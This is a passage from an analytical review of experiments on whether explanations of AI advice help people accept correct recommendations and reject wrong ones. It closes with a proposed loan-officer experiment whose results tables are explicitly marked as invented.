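Some participants had a firm belief about the right answer. One, judging whether a truck driver earned more than $50,000, knew that some drivers earn a lot and said he would ignore the AI. Participants without a firm belief studied the explanation more closely, but if they found nothing wrong with it, they usually deferred to the AI.

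Other users had beliefs about which features matter. They compared these with the AI's reasons and objected, for example, that age should count for more than education. A third kind of belief was about the AI's weaknesses, such as bias or trouble with unusual cases.

A feature attribution shows only how much each feature of a case affected the AI's output, so the user has to judge how much each one should count. The first loan officer can do so because she knows about seasonal trade. If she is wrong about it, the same chart will lead her to overrule correct advice.

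### Learning where the AI errs

The idea that people need a mental model of an AI's mistakes comes largely from a 2019 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, some of whom later ran the beer-review experiment. They called the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. In their experiments, people worked with an AI on a simulated assembly line and learned from experience when to accept its recommendations. Participants did better when a few features could describe the boundary, and when the AI failed consistently on one side of it.

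Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 loan applications, and 15 of its 20 errors are among the 25 applications from seasonal businesses. An officer who knows this can reverse the AI's advice for every seasonal business and follow it otherwise. She will be right on 85 applications (15 seasonal and 70 others), five more than the AI, even if she can't judge any individual file. She couldn't do this if the errors followed no pattern she could recognise.

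People can understand how an AI calculates its answer without knowing which cases it gets wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the two-feature formula helped people predict the model's prices but did not help them correct an inflated price in any of the experiments.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases. In experiments with 225 people on detecting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds, these descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people identify the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about an AI's errors affect their decisions. But the descriptions gave people new facts about the AI's record, which an ordinary explanation of a single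 recommendation does not do.

### Why similar cases helped more than feature attributions

Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation. Half of their participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right on ten of the 16.

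The explanation was a feature attribution for eight cases and, for the other eight, the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's answer and the true answer. Working alone, participants were right about 60% of the time on either task. With feature attributions, they scored 60.6% on incomes and 64.4% on biographies. With similar cases, they scored about 71% on both, better than the AI's 62.5%.

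Adding up the paper's counts for the two tasks shows where the difference arose:

| | Right with feature attributions | Right with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 114 of 130 (88%) | 114 of 130 (88%) |
| AI wrong | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |

Chen and colleagues give several reasons for this. Highlighted words drew people's attention before they had formed their own opinion, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". People also found exact weights hard to judge, and sometimes rejected correct advice over a trivial disagreement about one. When the explanation consisted of similar cases, people could first read the case they were deciding. The similar cases occasionally taught them something new about the task, and also let them see when the AI had failed on cases like the present one.

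This last reason seems to have mattered most. In 23 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, which never happened when its advice was correct. Participants were right in 20 of these 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55 (25%), hardly better than with feature attributions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from a warning that people could notice without knowing much about incomes or professions. However, some of these 23 decisions may have been easier, since participants working alone had been right on 15 of them, compared with 23 of the other 55.

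The feature attributions also showed when the AI was more likely to be wrong. It was wrong in 41 of the 64 decisions where the weights for and against its answer nearly cancelled out, compared with 37 of the other 144. But only a few participants mentioned this pattern. When the AI was wrong, participants were right at almost the same rate with the pattern (9 of 41 decisions) as without it (7 of 37). An explanation can thus contain signs of an error without helping users, if they don't know which part to look at.

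The experiment was small, and the researchers call their statistical analysis exploratory. Most participants had considerable experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. Because no condition gave participants advice without an explanation, comparing the two kinds of explanation is more informative than comparing them with the unaided judgments participants made when they first saw the cases.

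Chen and colleagues expected similar cases to be especially useful to people who know little about the task, because they can still notice that the AI has failed before. As evidence, they report that the five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with similar cases. However, the average participant improved by more than ten points, so these five gained no more than the others. People selected for low scores also tend to do better on a second attempt, whatever help they get.

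### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

If explanations work by drawing on what people already know, they should help more with familiar tasks. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, a subject they felt they knew something about. In the other, they predicted which type of tree covered an area of forest, a much less familiar subject.

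The researchers tested whether each explanation helped people understand the AI, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, feature attributions achieved the most, by showing how much each variable contributed to the prediction.

The theory predicts this pattern, but two tasks can differ in many ways besides familiarity. People may also feel they know about crime partly because of stereotypes, and an explanation that agrees with a stereotype could feel easy to understand without helping anyone judge the advice.

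Wang and Yin found no evidence that similar cases worked better than feature attributions, but Chen and colleagues found a clear advantage. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin's experiment used only examples that the AI had classified correctly, so participants could not learn from them that the AI had failed on similar cases. This explanation fits the counts from Chen and colleagues' experiment, although they proposed it after both results were known.

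### Reasons that look illegitimate

People also have beliefs about which reasons an AI should be allowed to use. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested how these beliefs affect reliance. In the study, 600 people decided whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher.

The researchers trained two AIs that gave identical recommendations for these biographies. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance". One group of participants saw the first AI's most influential words highlighted, another saw the second AI's, and a third saw no explanation. The recommendations were right for eight of the biographies.

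Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues found that participants accepted less of the advice when the highlights were gendered than when they were job-related. But participants did not become better at identifying wrong advice, and the small differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance.

Participants who rated the AI's procedures least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated them most fair overrode 31%. Among people who saw gendered highlights, those who gave lower fairness ratings overrode more of both the correct and the wrong advice, in about the same proportion. They were responding to whether the reasons looked legitimate, which was a poor guide to whether a particular answer was correct.

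These overrides changed whom the errors affected. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of male professors. Gendered highlights halved this gap to 9.7 points, and job-related highlights widened it. The gap narrowed partly because participants mistook more male professors for teachers, so errors shifted from women to men without becoming less common.

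People also need knowledge to recognise an unfair reason. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations helped people detect direct bias, where the AI uses a protected characteristic such as gender, but not indirect bias, where it uses something correlated with that characteristic. An officer who doesn't know that postcode is closely linked to ethnicity will see nothing wrong with a chart showing that postcode strongly influenced the AI's advice. In the study, explanations also tended to increase people's agreement with biased models.

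### Explanations that change beliefs

People also learn from explanations, so an explanation can change a user's beliefs and affect later decisions.

In 2023, Kevin Bauer, Moritz von Zahn and Oliver Hinz published two studies of how explanations change people's beliefs. In one, lay people played an investment game. In the other, property professionals estimated the prices of German apartments. Some participants decided alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw feature attributions. The attributions changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information, including in related decisions. But people revised their beliefs more readily when the attributions agreed with what they already thought. Attributions that match a misconception can therefore strengthen it, and people may keep a misconception even when the attributions contradict it.

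An explanation can also teach something false even when the advice is correct. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 160 people who learned to distinguish Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words.

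The AI's advice was always correct. Its wrong explanations pointed to details that were visible in the picture but described them as signs of the wrong style. The table shows the results for the four groups of 40. A language model scored the written descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Support in the main task | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change from first test | Score for descriptions |
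|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task and their understanding of it. The evidence that ability suffered is weak, because people who had seen wrong explanations still improved between the first and last tests, and they did not score significantly worse afterwards than those who had seen only the advice.

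When the researchers took the AI away, accuracy fell by 22.7 points among people who had received wrong explanations and by 22.5 points among those who had received only advice. The researchers point to the sharp fall, but anyone who loses an adviser that is always right will probably do worse. The group with correct explanations had a high final score, but it had done better from the start and improved no more than the advice-only group.

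The evidence that wrong explanations harmed people's understanding is somewhat better. People who saw wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower when describing the styles than people who saw only the advice (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but they did not differ significantly from the other two groups. They may therefore have learned to recognise the buildings from the correct labels while picking up false ideas about what distinguishes the styles.

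Wrong explanations hardly stopped people from following the advice either. Accuracy during the main task was only 1.9 points lower with them than with advice alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most participants were new to the subject and probably could not tell that the explanations were wrong.

Explanations can also correct misconceptions if designers know what those are likely to be. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. People who saw these later made better decisions on their own than people whose explanations covered only the AI's choice. For the second loan officer, such an explanation might start with the assumption that missed payments always signal trouble, then show why that assumption is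 wrong for a seasonal business.

### Whether expertise protects

If the theory is right, experts should benefit most from explanations, since they know more about the task and can spot a bad reason. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning specific and crediting effort rather than talent. GPT-4 advised them and was right 80% of the time.

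When given only the AI's advice, tutors were more reluctant than lay people to accept it, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed 66.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 75.5% for lay people, but they also rejected more of the correct advice. Overall accuracy was 70.3% for tutors and 74.2% for lay people, which implies that tutors accepted about 79% of correct advice and lay people about 87%. These rates give both groups almost the same sensitivity (d′) to whether advice was correct, 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for lay people.

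The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Working alone, they scored 69.6%, while lay people who had completed the same short training scored 71.4%. Being tutors apparently made them more confident about disagreeing with the AI without giving them more knowledge of the task.

Written reasons raised the share of wrong advice that people accepted from 66.0% to 75.0% among tutors and from 75.5% to 79.7% among lay people. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, although people with written reasons took almost twice as long over each judgment.

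People's beliefs about their own ability can matter as much as the ability itself. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI. Explaining the logic of the advice did not solve this problem.

Groups with more obvious expertise are not reliably protected from misleading explanations either. In the dermatology study, apparent support for wrong answers misled the physicians. Rationales swayed expert evaluators of innovation proposals about as much as they swayed volunteers, and competence did not clearly protect the medical students.

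Expertise does not consistently affect people's attitudes to AI. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess experiment in which more expert players trusted the AI less, and a manufacturing study in which more expert workers were more accepting of the AI's explanations. General expertise may be too broad a measure. A doctor with 20 years of experience will catch a particular error only if she knows the fact that exposes it and the explanation draws her attention to that fact.

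### Measuring mental models

The main objection to the theory is that it can explain any result after the fact. If an explanation helps, the theory can credit a correct belief; if it does harm, a mistaken belief or the disruption of a correct one; and if it has no effect, a lack of relevant beliefs. Chen and colleagues' three kinds of belief can account for both good and bad overrides. The researchers categorised participants' comments without knowing which decisions were correct, but they acknowledge that such comments cannot establish what caused a decision.

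To test the theory, researchers must measure people's beliefs before showing them the explanation. They can measure beliefs about the right answer by recording each person's unaided answer and confidence on the same case. They can measure beliefs about features by using a series of unaided decisions to estimate how much weight the person gives each feature. Guo and colleagues did something similar in the house-price experiment, but they used estimates from other people.

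Researchers can measure people's beliefs about the AI's errors by showing them new cases and asking whether the AI will get each one right. Asking people how well they understand the AI is a poor substitute, as Schuff and colleagues showed in a study with 200 people. The study used a simple program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words and mishandled some negations, so it classed "Wasn't good" as positive. Participants studied 20 of its judgments, half of them wrong, and then predicted its output for new sentences.

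The program felt more predictable to people who saw heat maps than to people who saw bar charts, although both displayed the same numbers. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how accurately people predicted the program's output. Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions worse but did not make the program feel less predictable to them. People who trusted the program more tended to predict its output less accurately. Most conditions had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of explanations.

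Even a good score on this test would show only that people can predict the AI's advice. To know when that advice will be wrong, they also need to know the right answer, or at least recognise the kinds of cases where the AI fails.

The theory can be tested if all three beliefs are measured in advance. A feature attribution should help the first loan officer reject wrong advice about seasonal businesses, where her knowledge conflicts with the AI's reasons. It should not help her with a type of business she knows nothing about, and it should make her reject correct advice more often where her beliefs are mistaken.

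## Experiments that would tell the theories apart

The competing theories make different predictions about when an explanation helps. The table shows each theory's prediction for how that benefit changes when one feature of the situation changes and the rest stay the same.

| Account | AI is right more often | Checking gets cheaper | Less time to decide | Wording is more fluent | User knows more | Result that would count against it |
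|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted agreement | Helps more | No change | No clear prediction | No change unless agreement rises | Helps less | People accept more correct advice and less wrong advice |
| Added information | Depends on what the user lacks | Little change | Helps less | No change | Helps less | An empty explanation helps just as much |
| Cheaper checking | Helps less, because people check less | Helps more | Helps more if the check is quick | No change | Little change | A quick check would expose the errors, but people accept just as many |
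| Overload | No change | Helps more | Helps less or does harm | Helps more if it is easier to read | Helps more | Long explanations do no extra harm to people with little mental capacity to spare |
| Persuasion | Helps more | Little change | Sways people more | Raises acceptance of correct and wrong advice | Sways people less | Better-written reasons do not raise acceptance of wrong advice |
| Mental models | No clear prediction | Little change | Helps less | No change | Helps more if the knowledge is accurate | People who know the relevant fact gain no more than people who don't |

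Some of these entries are inferred from the logic of an account rather than taken from anything its supporters have published. Some of the accounts are compatible with each other. For example, persuasion is one possible reason people agree with the AI more often.

The theories' predictions conflict most clearly on how prior knowledge affects the benefit of explanations. Novices should gain most if explanations work by supplying information that people lack, but if they work by connecting with what people already know, a loan officer who understands seasonal trade should gain more than one who doesn't.

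Existing results rarely settle such conflicts, because most fit several theories. On the law-school questions, Cohen and colleagues found that a language model's rationales led students to accept correct answers and recover from wrong ones more often. If the improvement in recovery is real, it is evidence that the rationales did more than change how often students agreed with the model. But the rationales could have supplied information, made the answers easier to check, or reminded students of something they knew. The experiment did not vary how hard the answers were to check or what the students knew, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

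### Cheap checks and revealing checks

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the best evidence that explanations help when they make checking easy. But whenever the AI was wrong, both the highlighted path and the written directions went through a wall. The researchers did this on purpose, to keep faulty explanations from confounding the comparison. Their experiments therefore varied how much effort a check took, but a completed check always exposed the error.

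A language model's rationale can be easy to read and still give nothing away. Khanna and colleagues assumed that this was true of the rationales they showed to medical students. The cost of checking an explanation and its diagnosticity (whether it gives errors away) are therefore separate properties, which can occur in four combinations:

| | A check exposes the error | A check does not expose the error |
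|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Highlighted path through a maze | Guideline passage that seems to support a wrong answer |
| Costly to check | Written directions through a maze | Convincing rationale for the wrong drug |

These examples come from three experiments with different tasks and participants, so comparing them cannot show which property matters. Designers need to know because the answer affects what they should build. If it is enough for an explanation to be easy to check, they can improve ordinary rationales by adding links and highlights. If the explanation must also contain a visible error when the advice is wrong, links will help little and may even make people more confident in wrong advice.

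Researchers can measure how diagnostic an explanation is before they run an experiment. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for written reasons. Raters judge whether a language model's answer is correct, with and without seeing its reasons. The score is the average of four accuracy rates, all for judgments made with the reasons:

- correct answers that raters had judged correctly from the answer alone
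- correct answers that they had misjudged
- wrong answers that they had judged correctly
- wrong answers that they had misjudged

Each rate counts equally, so a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 no matter how accurate the model is.

Training that made models more accurate did not consistently raise this score. With one small model, raters who saw the reasons caught about 72% of the grade-school maths errors that were not apparent from the answer alone. After the model was trained further on preferred responses, raters caught only 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the more fluent reasons hid the mistakes. Rewriting the reasons in another style did not help, but adding outside information did, such as a comparison of the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

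The raters in these tests were language models, and their ratings agreed only moderately with those of the 19 students in a validation study. Anyone who uses the score to choose explanations for an experiment should therefore check it against human ratings.

### Choices that move the result

Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because people who trust a nearly perfect AI are rarely misled, so every kind of explanation would look good. But selecting cases to reach a chosen accuracy also determines which errors people see. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors over short, medium and long paths so that participants would not notice a pattern. An ordinary AI's errors may well follow a pattern that users could learn.

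If researchers report separately how often people accept correct and wrong advice, readers can work out the effect of explanations for an AI with a different accuracy, provided that people would treat its advice the same way. An experiment can test that assumption. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, each participant saw a random 20 of 46 cases, so the AI was more accurate for some participants than for others. Researchers could use this variation to see whether explanations help more when the AI is right more often.

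It also matters whether people judge a case before they see the advice. *What's the Difference? (2026)* describes an experiment on self-diagnosis with a spoken AI assistant. Participants switched from their first diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with it and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. They took 6.0 seconds to make the final decision after disagreement and 2.7 seconds after agreement. In a design like this, an explanation has little chance to affect cases where the person and the AI agree, including those where both are wrong.

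If people make a judgment before they see the AI's advice, researchers can see what they thought without help, but making that judgment can also change how they use the advice. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, the harm from showing the AI's formula disappeared when people estimated each price first.

Palod and colleagues' results show how this can complicate comparisons between people who know more and people who know less. Participants rated their familiarity with each exam problem, then saw the AI's answer and judged whether it was correct. The table shows how often their judgments were right.

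| Familiarity with the problem | Answer only | Answer and reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% |

Reasoning traces seem to have helped people who lacked knowledge and hurt those who had it. But only participants who claimed to know the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's answer, so either their knowledge or having already answered could have changed how they used the trace. The figures in the top row are also very rough, because few participants could solve such problems.

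### Long runs of cases

Many experiments ask for 20 to 50 decisions in one sitting. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become careless as they go. Forty-seven participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options with an AI's help. The researchers arranged the biographies in ten blocks of five, with one wrong recommendation in each block, and showed the blocks in random order.

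Among people who did all 50 biographies in one session, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. They may have grown tired or come to trust the AI more.

To separate these explanations, the researchers had other participants do the blocks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Spacing out the blocks did not clearly reduce overreliance, but participants found the many sessions annoying, so the comparison does not rule out fatigue.

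The effect of explanations may also depend on how long the experiment lasts. In the group with short sessions, overreliance rose over time among people who saw highlighted words and fell slightly among those who did not. In the fitted trends, highlights added about two percentage points of overreliance in the first block and 20 in the last. Each group had only about a dozen people, so this pattern could easily be due to chance. But if it is real, a ten-case experiment and a 50-case experiment could lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

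### Predicting the AI instead of deciding

Some researchers test explanations with a *proxy task*, in which participants predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision themselves. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real decision task, using 24 photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would judge a meal's fat content to be above a certain level. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's advice.

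The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who predicted the AI's answers did equally well with both kinds, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. Of the people who made the decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, this group was right 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals.

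The researchers suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. A proxy task therefore cannot test theories in which people choose whether to make an effort.

Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people did the real task while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Experiments on mental effort therefore need measures that don't prompt people to think harder.

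In the real task, another group saw advice without explanations. Accuracy was 68% in that group and 74% among people who saw explanations. But only 19 people saw the advice alone, and the statistical test apparently treated all 2,016 decisions in the comparison as independent. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so the reported p-value of 0.02 makes the result look more certain than it was. The researchers did report that a repetition of the study gave the same main results.

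### How many people a test needs

In Haag's meta-analysis, adding an explanation improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. To compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the experiment 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 0.09, the formula gives about 1,940 people per group, or 3,880 in total.

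The theories mostly disagree about *interactions*, where the effect of an explanation depends on something else. For example, an explanation might add 0.09 when the advice is easy to check and nothing when it is hard to check. Testing this requires four groups: advice with and without an explanation, under easy and hard checking. The researcher subtracts one difference from another, so chance errors in all four averages add up. Each group must then be twice as large as in the simple comparison, about 3,880 people, and there are twice as many groups. The total is about 15,500 people, four times as many.

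Experiments in this field are far smaller. The persuasion experiment had 80 people for each kind of explanation, enough to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations with 80% power. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group, enough to detect only differences of about 0.79 standard deviations or more.

Giving each person more cases makes their scores more precise. If people's true accuracy averages 70% and varies by about 10 points from person to person, increasing the cases per person from 10 to 40 would halve the number of people needed. But people may behave differently by the fortieth case, as the biography experiment suggests.

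Experiments are more efficient when they test for an effect that a theory predicts will be large. The 0.09 is a net effect, in which better decisions on correct advice may offset worse decisions on wrong advice. In hard mazes, by contrast, the highlighted path reduced the odds of accepting a wrong answer almost sixfold. An experiment that scores the relevant kind of error separately can therefore be much smaller than one that measures only overall accuracy.

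### A proposed experiment

An experiment with loan applications would vary diagnosticity and the effort of checking separately. Participants work for a bank that approves an application only if it meets six written conditions, which stay on the screen. One condition is that the applicant has missed no more than one payment in the past year. The bank also has eight exceptions, which are not on the screen. For example, payments that a seasonal business misses during its winter closure do not count. The rules settle every case, so each recommendation is clearly correct or wrong.

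**Diagnostic and equally fluent explanations.** Each application has a 12-page file with three versions. For the bakery owner, the AI always recommends rejection and gives the same reason: "The applicant missed two payments in the past year, and the bank allows one."

| Version | What the file shows | Is the advice correct? | What happens if the officer checks the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | Two missed payments, open all year | Yes | The payment record confirms it |
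| Misread entry | One missed payment | No | The payment record contradicts it |
| Overlooked exception | Two missed payments, both during a winter closure | No | The payment record confirms it, but another page mentions the closure |

Each participant sees only one version of a file. The reason has the same wording in all three versions, so it is equally fluent in each. It is diagnostic for a misread entry, because checking it exposes the error, but not for an overlooked exception. Half of the recommendations are approvals with matching kinds of error, so that a general reluctance to lend is not mistaken for distrust of the AI.

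**Kinds of explanation and cost of checking.** Participants see one of four displays:

- the advice alone
- the advice with an empty rationale of the same length, such as "This recommendation follows from an assessment of the application against the bank's lending conditions"
- the advice with the real rationale, and a button that opens the file's contents page
- the advice with the real rationale, and a button that opens the page with the relevant entry

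The last two displays look the same, but checking the rationale takes a search in one and one click in the other. Judging the whole application without the rationale takes the same work in both.

**Mental load.** Half of the participants in each group hold a seven-digit number in mind while they decide, and the others hold a single digit. The longer number takes up more working memory without limiting time. A deadline would be a poorer test of overload because it would also leave less time for checking.

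**Prior knowledge.** Before the main task, each participant studies four of the eight exceptions, chosen at random, and then takes a quiz on all eight to measure what they learned. Because of the random assignment, participants who study a given exception will not tend to be more able or more interested in lending than the others.

**Cases and scoring.** Participants first judge eight applications without the AI, to measure their own skill. They then judge 24 with its advice, which they see from the start. The AI is right on 16, misreads an entry in four and overlooks an exception in the other four. The participant has studied two of those four exceptions. One recommendation in every block of three is wrong, so researchers can see whether acceptance changes over time. Participants earn a bonus for each correct decision but do not learn the answers until the end. The researchers score acceptance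 of correct advice and of each kind of wrong advice separately. They draw the cases from a large pool so that the results don't depend on a few applications.

**Beliefs and time.** Before, halfway through and after the main task, participants estimate how many of the AI's next 100 recommendations would be correct. The file opens one page at a time, and the software records how long each page stays open and how long participants spend on the rationale. This shows roughly where they look without using an eye tracker or asking them to think aloud. Timing should start when the advice appears. In the persuasion experiment, it started only once the whole explanation was on the screen, which left out most of the time people spent reading it.

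Researchers should first run a pilot study without explanations, as Hullman and colleagues recommend. If people given only the advice already catch nearly every error, an explanation can't help much, and the researchers should make the files harder.

The experiment needs 2,640 people, with 330 in each of eight groups (four displays, each with high and low load). This assumes that people accept about half of the wrong advice and that their general readiness to accept it varies by about 20 percentage points. The experiment would then have 80% power to detect whether the one-click button reduces acceptance of misread entries by five points more than it reduces acceptance of overlooked exceptions. It could also detect a ten-point difference in that effect between high and low load.

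### Three possible outcomes

The table gives invented results for people with low mental load. The first four columns of figures show how often they accept the AI's advice.

| Result | Correct advice | Misread entry | Overlooked exception, studied | Overlooked exception, not studied | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 75% | 50% | 45% | 60% | 66% |
| With rationale, if it persuades | 83% | 58% | 53% | 68% | 69% |
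| With rationale and one-click check, if checking matters | 80% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 73% |
| With rationale, if prior knowledge matters | 77% | 48% | 25% | 66% | 69% |

If the rationale only persuades, people will accept more advice of every kind, whichever page the button opens. The page records would probably show that they read the rationale but seldom checked it. If acceptance rises as much in the group with the empty rationale, people are responding to the mere presence of a reason. If it does not rise in that group, the content of the real rationale persuades them. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy would show whether the rationale raises trust in the AI generally or sways people only on the case in front of them.

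If checking matters, the one-click button should halve acceptance of advice based on misread entries, while the button that opens the contents page should change little. People who check should still miss exceptions the AI overlooked, and may accept that advice slightly more often because the payment record confirms the AI's reason. That result would show that an easy check helps only when it can expose the error, and so that the highlighted paths in the mazes worked only because they did both. But if the one-click button reduced acceptance of both kinds of error equally, making checks easy would seem to be enough. The page records might then show that people who opened one page went on to read others.

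If prior knowledge matters, the rationale helps people catch overlooked exceptions they have studied, but not the others. Reading about two missed payments might remind an officer of the rule for seasonal businesses and prompt a search for a winter closure. People who see only the advice have studied the same exceptions, so knowledge alone could not explain the difference between the groups. This result would also count against the idea that explanations mainly help people who know less.

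Overall accuracy is 69% whether the rationale persuades or works through prior knowledge, so only the separate scores can distinguish the two results. Real results would probably be a mixture, and the separate scores would show how large each effect was.

The comparison between high and low load tests the overload account. If that account is right, the real rationale should lower accuracy among people remembering seven digits but not among those remembering one, even though both groups read it. The rationale is only one sentence long, so even if it does no harm, a bar chart of 40 variables might still overwhelm people.

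The experiment is a weaker test of the information account. The same words accompany correct and wrong advice, so the rationale alone contains no information about whether the advice is correct. Any improvement in discernment must come from combining the rationale with the file or with what people already know. Another experiment could add facts that are missing from the file, such as a lawsuit against the applicant, and test whether people benefit more when they have no other way to learn them.

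### Experts at work

The invented bank's rules give every application a right answer. A real loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The officer may also know things that are not in the file, such as the reputation of a local business, and so may overrule the AI for good reasons that an experimenter cannot see.

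Errors may also be much rarer at work than in experiments. If an AI is wrong once in 50 cases, a loan officer may stop looking for mistakes, but an experiment with 24 cases at that error rate would often contain none. But an officer who has to answer for a bad loan has stronger reasons to check than a participant earning a small bonus.

Behaviour can also change over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance took such changes into account. They divide the overall effect of assistance at any point in time into two parts:

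overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when someone first uses the assistance. The habituation effect is the further change caused by having used it before. Explanations could have both effects. If they improved officers' accuracy by three points at first, but officers later stopped reading the files and lost four points, the overall effect would be a loss of one point. A one-hour experiment could detect the initial gain but end before the loss appeared.

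Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people assistance throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it for the rest at random times. A bank could apply this design to explanations alone, while giving all its officers the AI's advice throughout. Comparing officers who had just lost the explanations with those who had never had them would also show whether the explanations had improved or weakened the officers' own skills.

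Showing each officer explanations on only some cases, chosen at random, would be simpler, but it could give the wrong answer because anything the officer learned or any habit they formed on those cases would carry over to the others.

A field experiment also needs many officers, because thousands of decisions by a few people would mostly show how those few behave. If a bank gave explanations to half of its 60 loan officers, it could reliably detect a difference between the two groups' average performance only if the difference were at least about 0.7 standard deviations.
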